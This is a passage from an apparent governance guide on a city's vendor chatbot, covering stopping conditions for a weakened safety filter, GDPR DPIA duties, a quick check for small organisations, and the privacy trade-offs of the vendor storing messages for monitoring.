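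| Stopping condition | The filter misses more than 40 of 200 new harmful prompts in the minority language, or the chatbot once helps someone find a protected person |
| Response | Owner takes the chatbot offline within four hours, for the minority language in the first case and for everyone in the second |
| Dates | Switch on 15 February, first monthly test on 1 March, full review on 15 March and then every year |

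*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence (2026)*, a survey of robot safety, recommends that each monitored condition specify the assumption behind it, the signal, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible. This is a useful model for the stopping condition. Chatbots can't injure people directly as robots can, but a warning about either is of little use unless someone is responsible for responding by a deadline.

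The threshold of 40 misses (20%) is above the city's 15% limit because a small excess over the limit could be due to chance. If the true rate were still 14%, the filter would miss more than 40 prompts in less than 1% of tests. If it had risen to 25%, the test would trigger the stopping condition about 94% of the time. For results between 31 and 40 misses, the city should repeat the test within a week. The second condition needs only one confirmed case because someone could die while the city waits for another.

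Switching on 15 February gives the city 44 days to go back if it needs to. ETSI recommends that organisations be able to restore a "known good state" after an attack on an AI system, and the same precaution makes sense for a vendor's update. After 31 March the city can no longer go back, so it needs the phone line ready as a replacement. NIST recommends reviewing the cause of any shutdown and setting criteria for bringing the system back. The city could require a fix and a fresh test with no more than 30 misses.

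### Which steps the law requires

The duties in the table apply when the city has to carry out or revise a DPIA. The view that a weaker filter requires a review depends on the broad reading of Article 35(11).

| Step | Legal duty | Official advice or a voluntary standard | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the change | None specific to vendor notices | Version logs (EDPB), monitoring of third-party systems (NIST) | Recording the filter level |
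| Sort it by severity | None specific | A brief assessment first (ISO/IEC) | Ranking notices by worst plausible harm |
| Describe it and name those affected | Describe the processing and assess the risks to people | Consider vulnerable groups (EDPB) | Separate results for each language |
| Ask people | Seek the data protection officer's advice, and the views of those affected where appropriate | Record what the city did with the advice (EDPB) | Calling a shelter |
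| Test | No specific method | Test third-party systems (NIST) | Paired test and 15% limit |
| Choose measures | Address the risks | Consider alternatives without AI (NIST) | Comparing wrong blocks with missed harm |
| Decide | Consult the authority if high risk remains | Four conclusions and formal approval (EDPB) | The choice made here |
| Review | Review when the risk changes | Thresholds for switching a system off (NIST) | 40 misses, four hours and the review dates |

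The EDPB's explainer is a consultation version. NIST describes its playbook as voluntary and not a checklist, and is revising the framework the playbook is based on. An organisation can therefore use a different procedure, but it still has to meet the legal duties.

### What a small organisation can do in an hour

The charity with three employees can't run 2,000 prompts for every notice. If its chatbot only explains common terms and gives opening hours, an hour is usually enough for a first check:

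- 10 minutes to log the notice and save the current settings
- 10 minutes to write down the worst harm the change could do, and to whom
- 25 minutes to try 20 prompts, half of them in the second language its clients use most
- 15 minutes to decide, record the reason and set a date to look again

The prompts should include a few ordinary questions and a few from someone in crisis, as well as harmful ones. They should also include any prompt that caused trouble before, since Badagi and colleagues advise checking after an update whether old fixes still work.

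Such a small test can reveal a serious fault but can't show that the chatbot is safe. If a filter missed 30% of harmful messages in the second language, it would still catch all five harmful prompts 17% of the time. It would catch all of them only 3% of the time if there were ten. If the notice mentions a looser filter, the charity might therefore reasonably use all its prompts in that language to test harmful content.

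The charity needs a full assessment, rather than just the one-hour check, if the change could expose someone to violence, affects children, weakens a safeguard that the DPIA relies on, or lets the chatbot read files or take actions. It also needs one if the vendor will store more data or share it with another company, or if any of the 20 prompts produces a serious failure. If the charity can't do one, it should switch off the affected function. The one-hour check is for sorting changes and doesn't replace a DPIA that the law requires.

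### When the vendor starts storing messages

A change can pass every prompt test and still need a full assessment. Suppose the vendor announces in May a new monitoring system to catch people who spread a harmful request over several conversations. From 1 June, the vendor will store all messages for 90 days, and its staff will read those the system flags. The vendor expects to detect 4 of the 9 harmful conversations the city's filter now misses each month.

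The vendor would soon hold about 150,000 conversations at a time. The EDPB names long retention as a source of risk even when everything works as designed. Residents might stop asking for help simply because a stranger could read their messages, and a leak would add to the harm.

Removing names would only partly reduce the risk. Rao and colleagues list threats to privacy and security among the barriers to monitoring, and cite research on AI agents which found that timestamps and activity details can help identify a user. A message sent at 2 a.m. that mentions a particular street and three children could identify a family without naming anyone.

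The city should also check the safety benefit. If the vendor reviews a flagged conversation two days later, the review may stop the man from asking again, but he will already have his answer. The city should ask how quickly the vendor reviews messages, what it does next, and whether it uses them for anything else.

Suppose the vendor also offers to store only flagged conversations, for 30 days. If it flags 1% of the 50,000 conversations each month, it would hold about 500 at a time. Without the full history, it would miss some patterns and detect 3 harmful conversations a month instead of 4.

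| Option | Harmful conversations detected per month | Conversations stored at a time |
|---|---|---|
| No new monitoring | 0 | 0 |
| Flagged conversations for 30 days | 3 | 500 |
| All conversations for 90 days | 4 | 150,000 |

The city should store only flagged conversations. Storing every conversation would detect one more harmful conversation a month, but the vendor would have to hold another 149,500 conversations, nearly all of them harmless. Since a less intrusive option achieves most of the benefit, full storage would be hard to justify as necessary. The city should also limit who can read the messages, forbid other uses of them, and update its privacy notice before 1 June. The GDPR requires the city to tell residents how long it will keep their data, or how it sets that period.

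The data protection officer could own the monthly check on this decision, while the head of benefits keeps the power to stop the service. The stopping condition might be that the vendor keeps any flagged conversation for more than 30 days, or that more than 1,000 conversations are flagged in a month, twice the expected number. The city can measure both only if the vendor reports its deletions and flag counts, so the city should make that reporting a condition of accepting the monitoring.

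If the vendor insisted on storing everything, the risk could well remain high, because the messages contain sensitive information about people who depend on the service. The vendor is a processor and may handle the messages only on the city's instructions, so the city has grounds to object. If the objection failed, the city would have to find another product, end this use of the chatbot, or consult the authority before 1 June.

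If the vendor kept all messages for only three days, it would hold about 5,000 at a time. That might still be justified if an independent test showed that the vendor could detect attempts to locate people in shelters and stop them before the chatbot answered.
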